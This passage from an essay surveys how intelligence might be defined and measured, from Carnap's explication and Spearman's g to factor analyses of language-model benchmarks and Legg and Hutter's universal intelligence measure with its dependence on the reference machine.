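*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 1 April 2017) gives seven mock proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. It might refer to height, volume, weight or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and people who talk about larger machines don't have a particular measure in mind. Any future machine will therefore supposedly be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others. This parodies the argument that machines can't surpass human intelligence because nobody can say which measure of intelligence is the right one.

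The argument about size is obviously bad, since an oil tanker is larger than a person. We don't need to choose between length, volume and weight to know this, because the tanker is ahead on all three. If one thing scores higher than another on every relevant measure, any rule that rewards higher scores will rank it first, however the rule weights the measures. A concept can therefore have many measures, none of them privileged, and still allow clear comparisons.

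The parallel weakens when the measures disagree. A ten-metre rope is longer than a person but much lighter, and neither is obviously larger. Such cases matter little for size, because a large enough object is usually ahead on every measure we care about. For intelligence, they may be normal. Suppose one system is so much more capable than another that it has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead on any given ability. If the abilities are independent, its chance of being ahead on all of them is about 60 per cent for ten abilities and 0.6 per cent for a hundred.

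AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to defend the idea of AGI, and runs into this problem. The post defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than humans. It then concedes that even chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few specific ways, but argues that this stops mattering at some point, since humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases. A reader replies that however skilled AI systems become, they will probably always do some things that look very foolish to us. Being ahead on everything is therefore too strict a standard, both for AGI and for saying that people are smarter than chimpanzees. The natural replacement is being ahead on nearly everything that matters, which requires someone to decide what matters.

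People also agree much more about what counts as a measure of size than about what counts as a measure of intelligence. Nobody thinks density measures size, even though it is easy to measure and applies to the same objects. But people disagree about whether making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is a measure of intelligence.

The parody is still a good answer to anyone who says that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless because it has many measures. But it doesn't answer the claim that no set of metrics defines intelligence, because nobody has a defining set for "large" either. Things can be clearly large or small even though size has no defining conditions. Someone who denies that intelligence has a defining set can therefore consistently believe that machines will one day be far more intelligent than people.

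### Replacing the concept

Some people ask about specific capabilities instead of intelligence in general, just as a removal firm checks whether a sofa will go through a door by measuring its width, not its overall size. AGI Friday quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's remark that Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who both write about the risks of AI, avoid the term AGI and prefer to discuss the specific capabilities that concern them.

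The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested a less drastic solution in 1950, when he was trying to define probability. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for use in science. As Joseph Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Carnap thought we should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory and whether it is better than its rivals. He thought it made little sense to ask whether it is correct, because the original concept is too inexact to give a clear answer. His four criteria were similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and, least important, simplicity. A concept is fruitful if scientists can use it to state many general laws.

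Carnap's example of a successful replacement is "fish". The word once covered almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded mammals, because they could say much more that was true of all the remaining animals. The new concept matched the old one less closely than another definition might have, but it was more useful. Carnap also found that people used "probability" to mean both how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and he concluded that no single replacement could serve for both. Intelligence may also need more than one replacement, since a system can have either Minsky's ability to solve hard problems or Schank's ability to improve over time without having the other.

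The AI researcher Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Carnap's criteria for intelligence. A working definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Wang distinguishes it from a dictionary definition, which reports how people already use a word. He explains what each criterion requires:

- **Common usage.** The definition must apply to an ordinary human being. It mustn't exclude animals, aliens or machines from the start, and it mustn't be so broad that a program for sorting lists counts as intelligent.
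- **A sharp boundary.** It shouldn't rely on other vague words, such as "thinking" or "mind". Wang believes that intelligence comes in degrees, and in that case the definition should tell us how to determine the degree.
- **Fruitful research.** It should tell people who build AI systems which features of the human mind they need to reproduce and which they can ignore.
- **Simplicity.** It should pick out a few essential features from which many others follow.

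Wang's own definition of intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By that standard, as by Schank's, a chess program that never learns isn't intelligent. Wang admits that the criteria for choosing a definition conflict and that researchers weigh them subjectively. So values also affect this choice, although people can compare the definitions on stated grounds.

Chen uses the same four criteria to compare six existing definitions, and requires that a definition not be seriously deficient in any of them. Defining intelligence as a person's time over 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Defining it as an IQ score comes closer. IQ scores are exact and have been very fruitful in the study of people, but this is essentially Boring's definition and is just as narrow. Average scores have also risen by 5 to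 25 points per generation, and many researchers think intelligence itself has risen less. A machine may also score highly because of narrow methods or familiar questions.

Chen ultimately prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. This definition covers people, animals and machines. Under it, prediction alone isn't enough, since a system might foresee a flood and do nothing about it. But the definition is less exact than an IQ score until someone specifies what counts as a benefit, which is not obvious for a chatbot.

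With explication, a defining set of metrics no longer has to match the everyday concept of intelligence. Even if no set can do that, researchers can define a replacement concept as exactly as they like. One objection is that this changes the subject, because someone who asks whether an octopus is intelligent is asking about the everyday concept. But people now accept that a whale is not a fish, because the zoologists' concept of a fish proved much more useful than the old one. A replacement for the everyday concept of intelligence would also have to be useful, since exactness alone, which Boring's definition had, is not a reason to adopt a concept.

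Temperature shows how a replacement can gain acceptance, and that people can measure something before they can define it. People first judged heat by touch, which is unreliable because the same tepid water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. By the eighteenth century they had good thermometers but no theory of what the thermometers measured. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed by several degrees in between, and nobody had an independent way to tell which was right. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared instruments of the same type and preferred air thermometers because they agreed best with one another. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. Physicists went on to explain temperature by the motion of molecules, and could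 then explain why the earlier thermometers had worked and where they had gone wrong.

Boring hoped for something similar when he offered his definition as a starting point until psychologists knew more. The history of temperature shows that his hope was reasonable, but intelligence may not turn out the same way. Chen quotes Carnap's warning that psychologists have sometimes defined a quantity exactly by describing a test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and abandoned it. Even a complete theory of intelligence might not set a threshold for being intelligent, just as the physics of temperature doesn't determine how many degrees make a bath hot.

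Temperature also had an advantage that intelligence may lack, in that two good thermometers in the same bath agree to within a fraction of a degree. Chen cites a meta-analysis of studies that gave the same people both IQ tests and tests of complex problem-solving. The overall correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two kinds of test could be imperfect measures of one ability, or measures of different but correlated abilities.

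## Test scores as signs of a hidden ability

Two good thermometers agree because both respond to the same temperature. Psychologists have often explained the weaker agreement between mental tests in a similar way, by proposing that each score depends partly on an ability that affects all the scores and partly on other things. This ability is a latent variable, which means that psychologists can't observe it and have to infer it from the pattern of scores. On this view, a test only has to be a fallible sign of the ability, so nobody has to find a test that all intelligent systems pass and all others fail.

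### Why scores go together

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Researchers have since found this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, almost everywhere they have looked. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between tests of different mental abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50, and note that the pattern also appears in dogs, orangutans and deer.

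Spearman explained it by a single general ability, *g*. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is

*x* = *λg* + *e*

Both *x* and *g* are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test's loading, *λ*, is its correlation with *g*. The error *e* covers everything else that affects the score, such as a special skill, luck or a badly worded question. Since *e* is unrelated to *g*, the general ability accounts for *λ*² of the variance in the scores. That is 64 per cent for a test with a loading of 0.8 and 25 per cent for one with a loading of 0.5.

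No single test is therefore decisive. If everything follows a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people whose *g* is one standard deviation above average will still score below average on the first test, and about 28 per cent will on the second.

Nobody can observe *g*, but psychologists can calculate the loadings from the correlations between tests. If the errors on different tests are unrelated, two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. The two tests above correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A third test with a loading of 0.6 would correlate at 0.48 with the first and 0.30 with the second. A psychologist who knew only those three correlations could calculate 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64, the square of the first test's loading. Factor analysis does this for many tests at once by finding the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations.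 In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

Adding up scores gives a better measure of *g* because the errors partly cancel. If ten tests each have a loading of only 0.5, *g* accounts for about 77 per cent of the variance in their total, and with thirty such tests it accounts for about 91 per cent. The choice of tests hardly matters, which Spearman called the indifference of the indicator. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which the general factors from independently constructed batteries correlated at more than 0.95. On the latent-variable view, two batteries can measure the same thing without sharing a question, whereas Bridgman's doctrine implied that two intelligence tests would give two concepts of intelligence.

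Even thirty tests wouldn't define *g*, though. Some error remains, so two people can have identical scores on all thirty and still differ in *g*, which violates the same-scores condition. The model also has no threshold for being intelligent, because 0 on its scale is the average of the people tested. And it describes only how people differ. If everyone in a population had the same abilities, their scores would differ only by error, so the tests wouldn't correlate and factor analysis would find no *g*, even if everyone were very clever.

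### One ability or many small ones

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate in Spearman's pattern without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a different sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 100 small abilities. One test uses 64 of them and another uses 25, and each person's score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. If the samples are random, the tests will share about 16 abilities, a quarter of the first test's 64. The correlation is then 16 / √(64 × 25) = 0.40, the same as Spearman's model gives for loadings of 0.8 and 0.5. The calculation by which *g* explained 64 per cent of the first test would give the same figure here, but it would now be the share of the small abilities that the test uses.

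Psychologists therefore can't use a good statistical fit to choose between Spearman's and Thomson's models. They test fit by comparing the correlations a model predicts with the observed ones, and both models predict the same correlations. So do other accounts, such as the theory that abilities start out separate and help one another grow, which resembles the property clusters discussed earlier. This is why Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity that hardly anyone disputes, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity.

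To choose between the theories, researchers need another kind of evidence, such as how test scores change after training or an injury. A change in Spearman's general ability would shift the scores on all tests in proportion to their loadings, whereas a change in a few of Thomson's small abilities would shift only the scores on tests that used them.

The choice between Spearman's and Thomson's views affects whether intelligence can have a definition. If Spearman was right, psychologists are roughly where physicists were with early thermometers, measuring a single quantity that they might later explain. If Thomson was right, a total score is more like a price index, which can be very useful even though it doesn't correspond to any single thing in the economy. The score would also depend on which tests were included, as a price index depends on which goods are counted.

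### Giving the tests to a program

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a program, written as a student project, that took IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of code, and it identified each question's type from keywords and then applied a rule for that type. For a number series, it checked whether the numbers went up by equal steps, by equal ratios, by adding the previous two and so on. To find letters that end one word and begin another, as in "wi..nt", it searched a list of about 25,000 words for an answer such as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent". It couldn't attempt most other types, including picture questions, so the testers gave it the average score for guessing on those. They also retyped most questions into a form it could read.

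The program averaged 96 on twelve tests, where the human average is about 100. It averaged about 106 on the eight tests that came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and about 78 on the other four, with scores of 59 and 60 on two of them. It did best on questions about patterns and calculation, and worst on questions about general knowledge and language.

The one-factor model helps explain how such a simple program could do this well. Completing a number series has a high loading on *g* in people, so people who are good at it tend to be good at many other things. A program that completes series by checking a list of formulas has none of those other abilities, so its score isn't evidence of broad ability, as the same score would be for a person.

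Psychologists call the requirement that fails here measurement invariance. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever group they are in. In the model, the loading must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people with a given *g*. An English vocabulary test isn't invariant between native speakers and people just learning English, because a learner will score lower than an equally able native speaker. A mental arithmetic test would have a loading near zero in a group that secretly used calculators.

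Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, conclude that loadings found in people don't carry over to machines. Series completion has a high loading in people, yet a simple program can do it. Reading distorted letters, which websites use to keep automated programs out, presumably has a very low loading because people do it without thinking, yet the machines of the time couldn't do it. A test made up of questions that current machines fail would separate people from machines rather than measure intelligence, and testers would have to replace it every time the machines improved.

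Testers also can't work out new loadings for machines, because loadings come from correlations across a population. People form a natural population, but someone could program a machine to behave in any computable way, including solving the hard questions in a test and failing the easy ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider the idea of an average machine ridiculous. They propose deriving each question's difficulty mathematically instead of from how many test-takers get it right. One of them had already built such a test, using series whose difficulty depended on the length of the shortest program that could generate them. People's scores on it correlated well with their IQs, but the 960-line program could do slightly better than the people.

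None of this counts against using IQ tests on people, because almost everyone shares many abilities that the tests don't measure, such as recognizing objects and following a conversation. The program had none of these abilities, so its scores didn't reveal most of what it lacked.

### A general factor in language models

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought it unclear whether machines have a *g* factor. Researchers can now look for one in language models, because public leaderboards list the scores of thousands of them on the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They compared scores on twelve tests, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge. The scores correlated positively, and a single factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance.

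The factor is also large in later analyses. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses 19 sets of puzzles from one benchmark, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten well-known benchmarks, and Krakauer covers five.

| Study | Models | Tests | Explained by the largest factor |
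|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of the variance |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Kearns leaves out the variance specific to each test, which makes its percentage larger. Krakauer uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that varies most between models and doesn't account separately for error. Even with five completely unrelated tests, the largest component would explain at least 20 per cent of the variance.

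These studies also disagree about how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds only one. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the largest factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance, but up to three factors are larger than chance would produce. Kearns used the same check, which suggested five factors.

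Still, the largest factor seems to explain more in language models than in people. This could mean that models have a more unified intelligence than we do, but it could also come from how researchers choose the models. Suppose a group of people, half small children and half adults, takes two tests. Within each age group, the two skills are unrelated and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, but the adults average 4 points more on both tests. The correlation across the whole group is then 0.8, and a factor analysis would show a strong general factor that is mostly age.

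Size may play the same role in language models that age plays in people. The models in Kearns's sample range from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Size accounts for about 47 per cent of the variance in the largest factor, and Kearns suspects that the factor is largely a stand-in for size. After adjusting for size, the average correlation between tests falls from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation found in people.

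Kearns also built a model that accounts for size and lets scores level off as they near their limits. In this model, the dominant factor split into two, which explained 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But it split in almost the same way when Kearns adjusted only for the levelling off, so the split is weak evidence that size was responsible.

Release date has a similar effect, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Krakauer also reports that the factor has weakened, from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. The later group contains only four models, which is too few to show a change.

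The factor might still be an ability even if it depends heavily on model size. Children get better at almost everything as their brains mature, and we don't conclude that their abilities are just age. Extra parameters might improve a single general ability that a model uses for every task, or they might improve thousands of separate skills at once. Spearman and Thomson disagreed about the same question in people, and correlations between scores can't settle it for people or for models.

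A high correlation between benchmarks can even be a problem for their designers. Kearns is concerned with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers intended. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a geography test. Otherwise there is no reason to say that they measure mathematics in particular. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports loadings above 0.76 for all ten benchmarks and treats this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

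Benchmarks don't always overlap so much. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a general factor explains almost all the differences between models on two broad benchmarks, but much less on tests of mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which measures the overlap by giving each question one loading on a general factor and another on a factor specific to its benchmark. If the benchmark-specific loadings were close to zero for every question in a benchmark, it would add almost nothing to what the others measure.

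Krakauer looks for narrower abilities by subtracting the general component from the scores and correlating what is left. Competition mathematics then correlates positively with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, while correlations between tests from different pairs are mostly negative. The subtraction by itself pushes correlations below zero, because a model that is above its own general level on some tests has to be below it on others. With five tests that count about equally, this would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The negative correlations therefore need not mean that models trade one kind of ability for another. Only the way the tests pair up can be evidence of narrower abilities, and that pattern comes from 19 models.

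### Doing without the hidden ability

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that people who evaluate language models should stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind the attempt:

- **Generality.** A system should do well on a broad range of tasks. They define its generality as its average performance over a task distribution.
- **Stability.** Some fixed set of tasks can stand for all the tasks that matter.
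- **Realism.** Intelligence is a real property of a system, and it explains how well the system does on each task.

They keep only generality. They object to stability because tasks change, and a system built for a fixed set of tasks can fail on others. In their example, an engineer designs a robot for handball and badminton and finds that it can't play polo. Against realism, they argue that researchers don't agree on what the hidden property is and can evaluate systems without it. They also point out that the models with the best scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, aren't always the ones that users prefer when they compare answers.

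The case against stability is convincing, but the case against realism is weaker. In the paper's robot example, a third engineer assumes that robots have a hidden "athletic intelligence" and fails, supposedly because no finite set of hidden quantities can fit three sports with conflicting demands. But three quantities are enough, one for ability at each sport. The paper's definition of realism allows any number of hidden quantities, so any performance on a finite list of tasks fits it. Realism is a substantial claim only if it means that a few hidden quantities account for performance on many tasks, and factor analysis can test that.

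The results with users don't refute realism either. A puzzle score may fail to predict which answers people prefer because the puzzles have a low loading on general ability, or because people prefer answers for other reasons, such as a friendly tone.

Dhar and colleagues also see a problem with their own average. A system that fails only the easiest tasks could have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and, following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others, measure generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster along the scale of difficulty. Systems that do all the easier tasks before failing score higher on this measure. But by their formula, a system that can do every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder is about eleven times as general as one that can do every task up to difficulty 10. The formula is reasonable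 for comparing systems of similar ability, but on its own it isn't a measure of general intelligence.

A realist can cite successful predictions as a reason to believe in a hidden ability. Kearns left out each of the 19 sets of puzzles in turn, estimated every model's abilities from the other 18, and then predicted how the best-scoring fifth of models would do on the missing set. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions based on size alone, so the estimated abilities contain information that size doesn't. This is evidence that a few quantities, five in this case, summarize a great many scores, but not that each is a single thing inside the model, because Thomson's overlapping abilities would also allow such predictions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) is likewise cautious, treating the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

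### Two definitions and a gap between them

Gignac and Szodorai defend a realist view in which intelligence is a construct, like energy in physics or fitness in biology. Physicists can't observe energy directly, but they still talk about it and not just about their instrument readings. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity exercised through computational algorithms.

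Another answer to the complaint that intelligence tests don't predict usefulness is that the definition includes the word "maximal", so it concerns what a system can do at its best, not what it usually does. Even in people, intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much they typically engage in intellectual activity.

The word "novel" excludes Block's stored-answer machine, even though looking up an answer is a computational algorithm, because no question in the test is new to a machine that already holds a reply to it. But novelty is hard to guarantee. Gignac and Szodorai require that a test-taker has never seen the test and ideally doesn't even know what type of question to expect. Most language models learn from huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. A general factor in their scores could therefore be a factor of achievement. Models with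 more and better training data might do better on every benchmark, much as pupils at good schools do better in every subject. Ilić and Gignac leave this possibility open, and call what they found "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence.

If human and artificial intelligence are defined as different constructs, a person and a machine with the same score needn't have the same amount of any trait. Comparing them on one scale would require evidence that the test has measurement invariance between people and machines, and IQ tests clearly lack it in the case of the 960-line program.

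Gignac and Szodorai also give "artificial general intelligence" an unusual meaning. For them, it reflects the variance that different AI systems' performances share, just as *g* does in people. Most people use the term to mean a level of ability, roughly that of a human. Ilić and Gignac accept that, under the shared-variance definition, artificial general intelligence would be present at every level of performance. A hundred weak models could display it if those that were slightly better at one task were also slightly better at the others. A single machine that could do everything a person can would not display it until there were other machines to compare it with.

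## How the result depends on the choice of tasks

The choice of mental tests hardly matters when testing people, but this isn't guaranteed to hold for machines, animals or aliens. When two systems are good at different things, the tasks testers choose and how they weight them can determine which counts as more intelligent and whether either counts as intelligent at all.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning and search, seems to show that no system can be better at learning in general than any other. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a hidden rule gives the answer yes or no for each of three objects. A learner sees the first two answers and has to predict the third. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. One learner, the repeater, predicts that the third answer will match the second. Another, the reverser, predicts the opposite.

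| Answers under the hidden rule | Repeater | Reverser | Equal weights | Weights in an orderly world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Right | Wrong | 12.5% | 35% |
| Yes, yes, no | Wrong | Right | 12.5% | 5% |
| Yes, no, yes | Wrong | Right | 12.5% | 5% |
| Yes, no, no | Right | Wrong | 12.5% | 5% |
| No, yes, yes | Right | Wrong | 12.5% | 5% |
| No, yes, no | Wrong | Right | 12.5% | 5% |
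| No, no, yes | Wrong | Right | 12.5% | 5% |
| No, no, no | Right | Wrong | 12.5% | 35% |

With equal weights, both learners are right half the time, and so is every other learner. The eight rules form four pairs, and the two rules in each pair agree on the first two answers but differ on the third, so any prediction of the third answer is right for one rule and wrong for the other. Seeing more answers doesn't help. If there are thirty objects and the first twenty answers are all yes, 1,024 rules still fit, and 512 of them give yes for the next object.

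The theorem assumes that every rule has the same weight. That amounts to tossing a fair coin for each answer, and nobody can learn to predict a fair coin. With the weights in the last column, the repeater is right 80 per cent of the time and the reverser 20 per cent. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the laws of physics make our universe a special case, so the tasks that matter in it aren't weighted equally. An animal relies on this unequal weighting when it avoids a kind of berry that made it ill. Past regularities don't prove there will be future ones, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to stop.

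Majumdar reasonably concludes from the theorem that any claim about general learning ability assumes a task distribution, whether or not the speaker states one. It doesn't follow that general intelligence is impossible. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter answer a critic who drew that conclusion. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their definition because they don't weight environments equally. They couldn't weight them equally anyway, since their definition covers infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 100 per cent.

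### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter wanted weights that didn't depend on any culture or species, so they took them from the theory of computation. In their framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the environment repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

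The agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its values in all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, *V* is the agent's value in it, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

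Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests already reward people for applying it. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that favours simple explanations will do well in simple environments, so it will score well on a measure that gives those environments the most weight.

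By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score. Legg and Hutter place it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that learner does fairly well in many environments. This fits the ordinary idea that general intelligence requires breadth. But they admit that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory information. A definition of intelligence that ranked people below a simple algorithm would be hard to accept.

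Nobody can calculate *K* exactly for every environment, so building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Even someone who could calculate it would first have to decide which computer to run the programs on.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealized general-purpose computer that runs the program. Suppose agent P has a value of 1 in environment 1 and 0 everywhere else, while agent Q has a value of 1 in environment 2 and 0 everywhere else. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for environments 1 and 2 are 1 bit and 3 bits long, so P scores 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and Q scores 2⁻³ = 0.125. On another machine, the lengths are swapped, so P scores 0.125 and Q scores 0.5. Q now ranks as the more intelligent agent,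 although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can change *K* by only a limited amount. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so the shortest programs for the same output on two machines never differ in length by more than the length of the translator. For a file of a million random bits, a 100-bit translator makes almost no difference to *K*. But universal intelligence puts *K* in an exponent, where a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

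The limit therefore guarantees very little about rankings. If the translators take *c* bits in each direction, changing machines could divide P's score by as much as 2*ᶜ* and multiply Q's by as much as 2*ᶜ*. P is certain to stay ahead only if its original score is more than 2²*ᶜ* times Q's, or about 10⁶⁰ times for 100-bit translators. Since no score exceeds 1, Q would have to score less than 10⁻⁶⁰, which means failing at practically every simple task.

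Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined the worst cases and found that the effect has almost no limit.

Their results concern AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer could run. AIXI starts by treating the weights 2^(−*K*) as the probabilities of the environments it might be in, updates them as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

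Leike and Hutter show how to make AIXI follow almost any policy, however foolish:

- Pick a policy that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing.
- Design a trap, an environment that behaves just like the usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but never gives another reward once the agent departs from it.
- Choose a reference machine on which the trap has such a short program that AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in the trap.

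While AIXI obeys the policy, the trap and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence against the trap and stays 99 per cent sure of it. If it disobeyed, it would have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever getting another reward, so it obeys as long as it expects obedience to earn more than about 0.01. If the task is to predict a series of bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI will do the same, while an agent that tosses a coin will get half of them right.

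The same method works on the measure itself. One can design an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine on which it comes arbitrarily close to the top score.

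They even construct a machine that gives every agent the same score if only rewards within a fixed lifetime count. Each program for this machine begins with one arbitrary bit for every step of the agent's life, and the machine reverses the agent's choice wherever the bit is 1. The measure gives every string of bits the same weight, so either choice has the same expected result. This brings back the no-free-lunch result that weighting by simplicity was supposed to avoid. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a machine that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

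### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Their theorems show that no ranking follows from the formula alone. But Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, so the measure might still work if someone could explain what makes a machine natural. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this.

Legg and Hutter proposed limiting the complexity of the reference machine, measured for example by the number of internal states and symbols it uses. This excludes many elaborate machines, but several simple ones remain, and researchers still have to choose the limit.

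Markus Müller tried to avoid such choices. He considered how likely it is that one machine imitates another, given the length of the translator between them, and looked for a set of probabilities that this process would leave unchanged. This would have given a high probability to machines that others imitate easily, without favouring any machine in advance. Leike and Hutter report that no such set of probabilities exists.

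A third suggestion is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one. This doesn't settle which machine is the standard, and it may not exclude the traps. Leike and Hutter estimate that a machine with the 99 per cent trap needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy that the trap enforces, but it can also be short if that policy is simple, such as "always do nothing".

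Leike and Hutter also mention a symmetrical weighting, which they credit to Legg and Veness, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. One such weighting pairs every environment with a mirror image of equal weight, in which each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*. The first-action trap then has no effect, because its mirror image rewards the action that the original punishes. But someone could design a trap whose first reward reveals which version the agent is in. An agent that happened to use that clue correctly would do well in both versions, and one that misread it would do badly in both.

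Another remedy is to improve AIXI instead of changing the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI can overcome a bad prior if it explores more, for example by Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that were the real one. An agent that explores can discover that the trap doesn't exist, but its score still depends on how much weight the examiner gives each environment.

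Some critics reject weighting by simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's aim of relating intelligence to success in a wide range of environments, but not their appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who shares that view could weight tasks by how often they come up in real life, or by how much people care about them. Those weights would depend on human life, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

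Leike and Hutter prove that, if every environment a computer could simulate counts, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. This simpler test, which needs no weights, therefore can't show that one agent is more intelligent than another. If one agent does better than another in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. Another environment reproduces that history and then rewards only what the supposedly worse agent does.

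That proof depends on including every environment, however perverse. Over a restricted range, one agent can be so far ahead that the exact weights don't matter. Suppose we shortlist ten simple reference machines, and all of them give at least 99 per cent of the total weight to the same group of environments. An agent with a value of at least 0.9 in each of those environments will average at least 0.891 on every machine, while an agent with a value of at most 0.5 in each will average at most 0.505. This supports Legg and Hutter's expectation that the choice between simple machines would matter little for very capable agents, but only if the shortlisted machines agree that closely, and someone still has to choose the shortlist.

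### Learning within a scope

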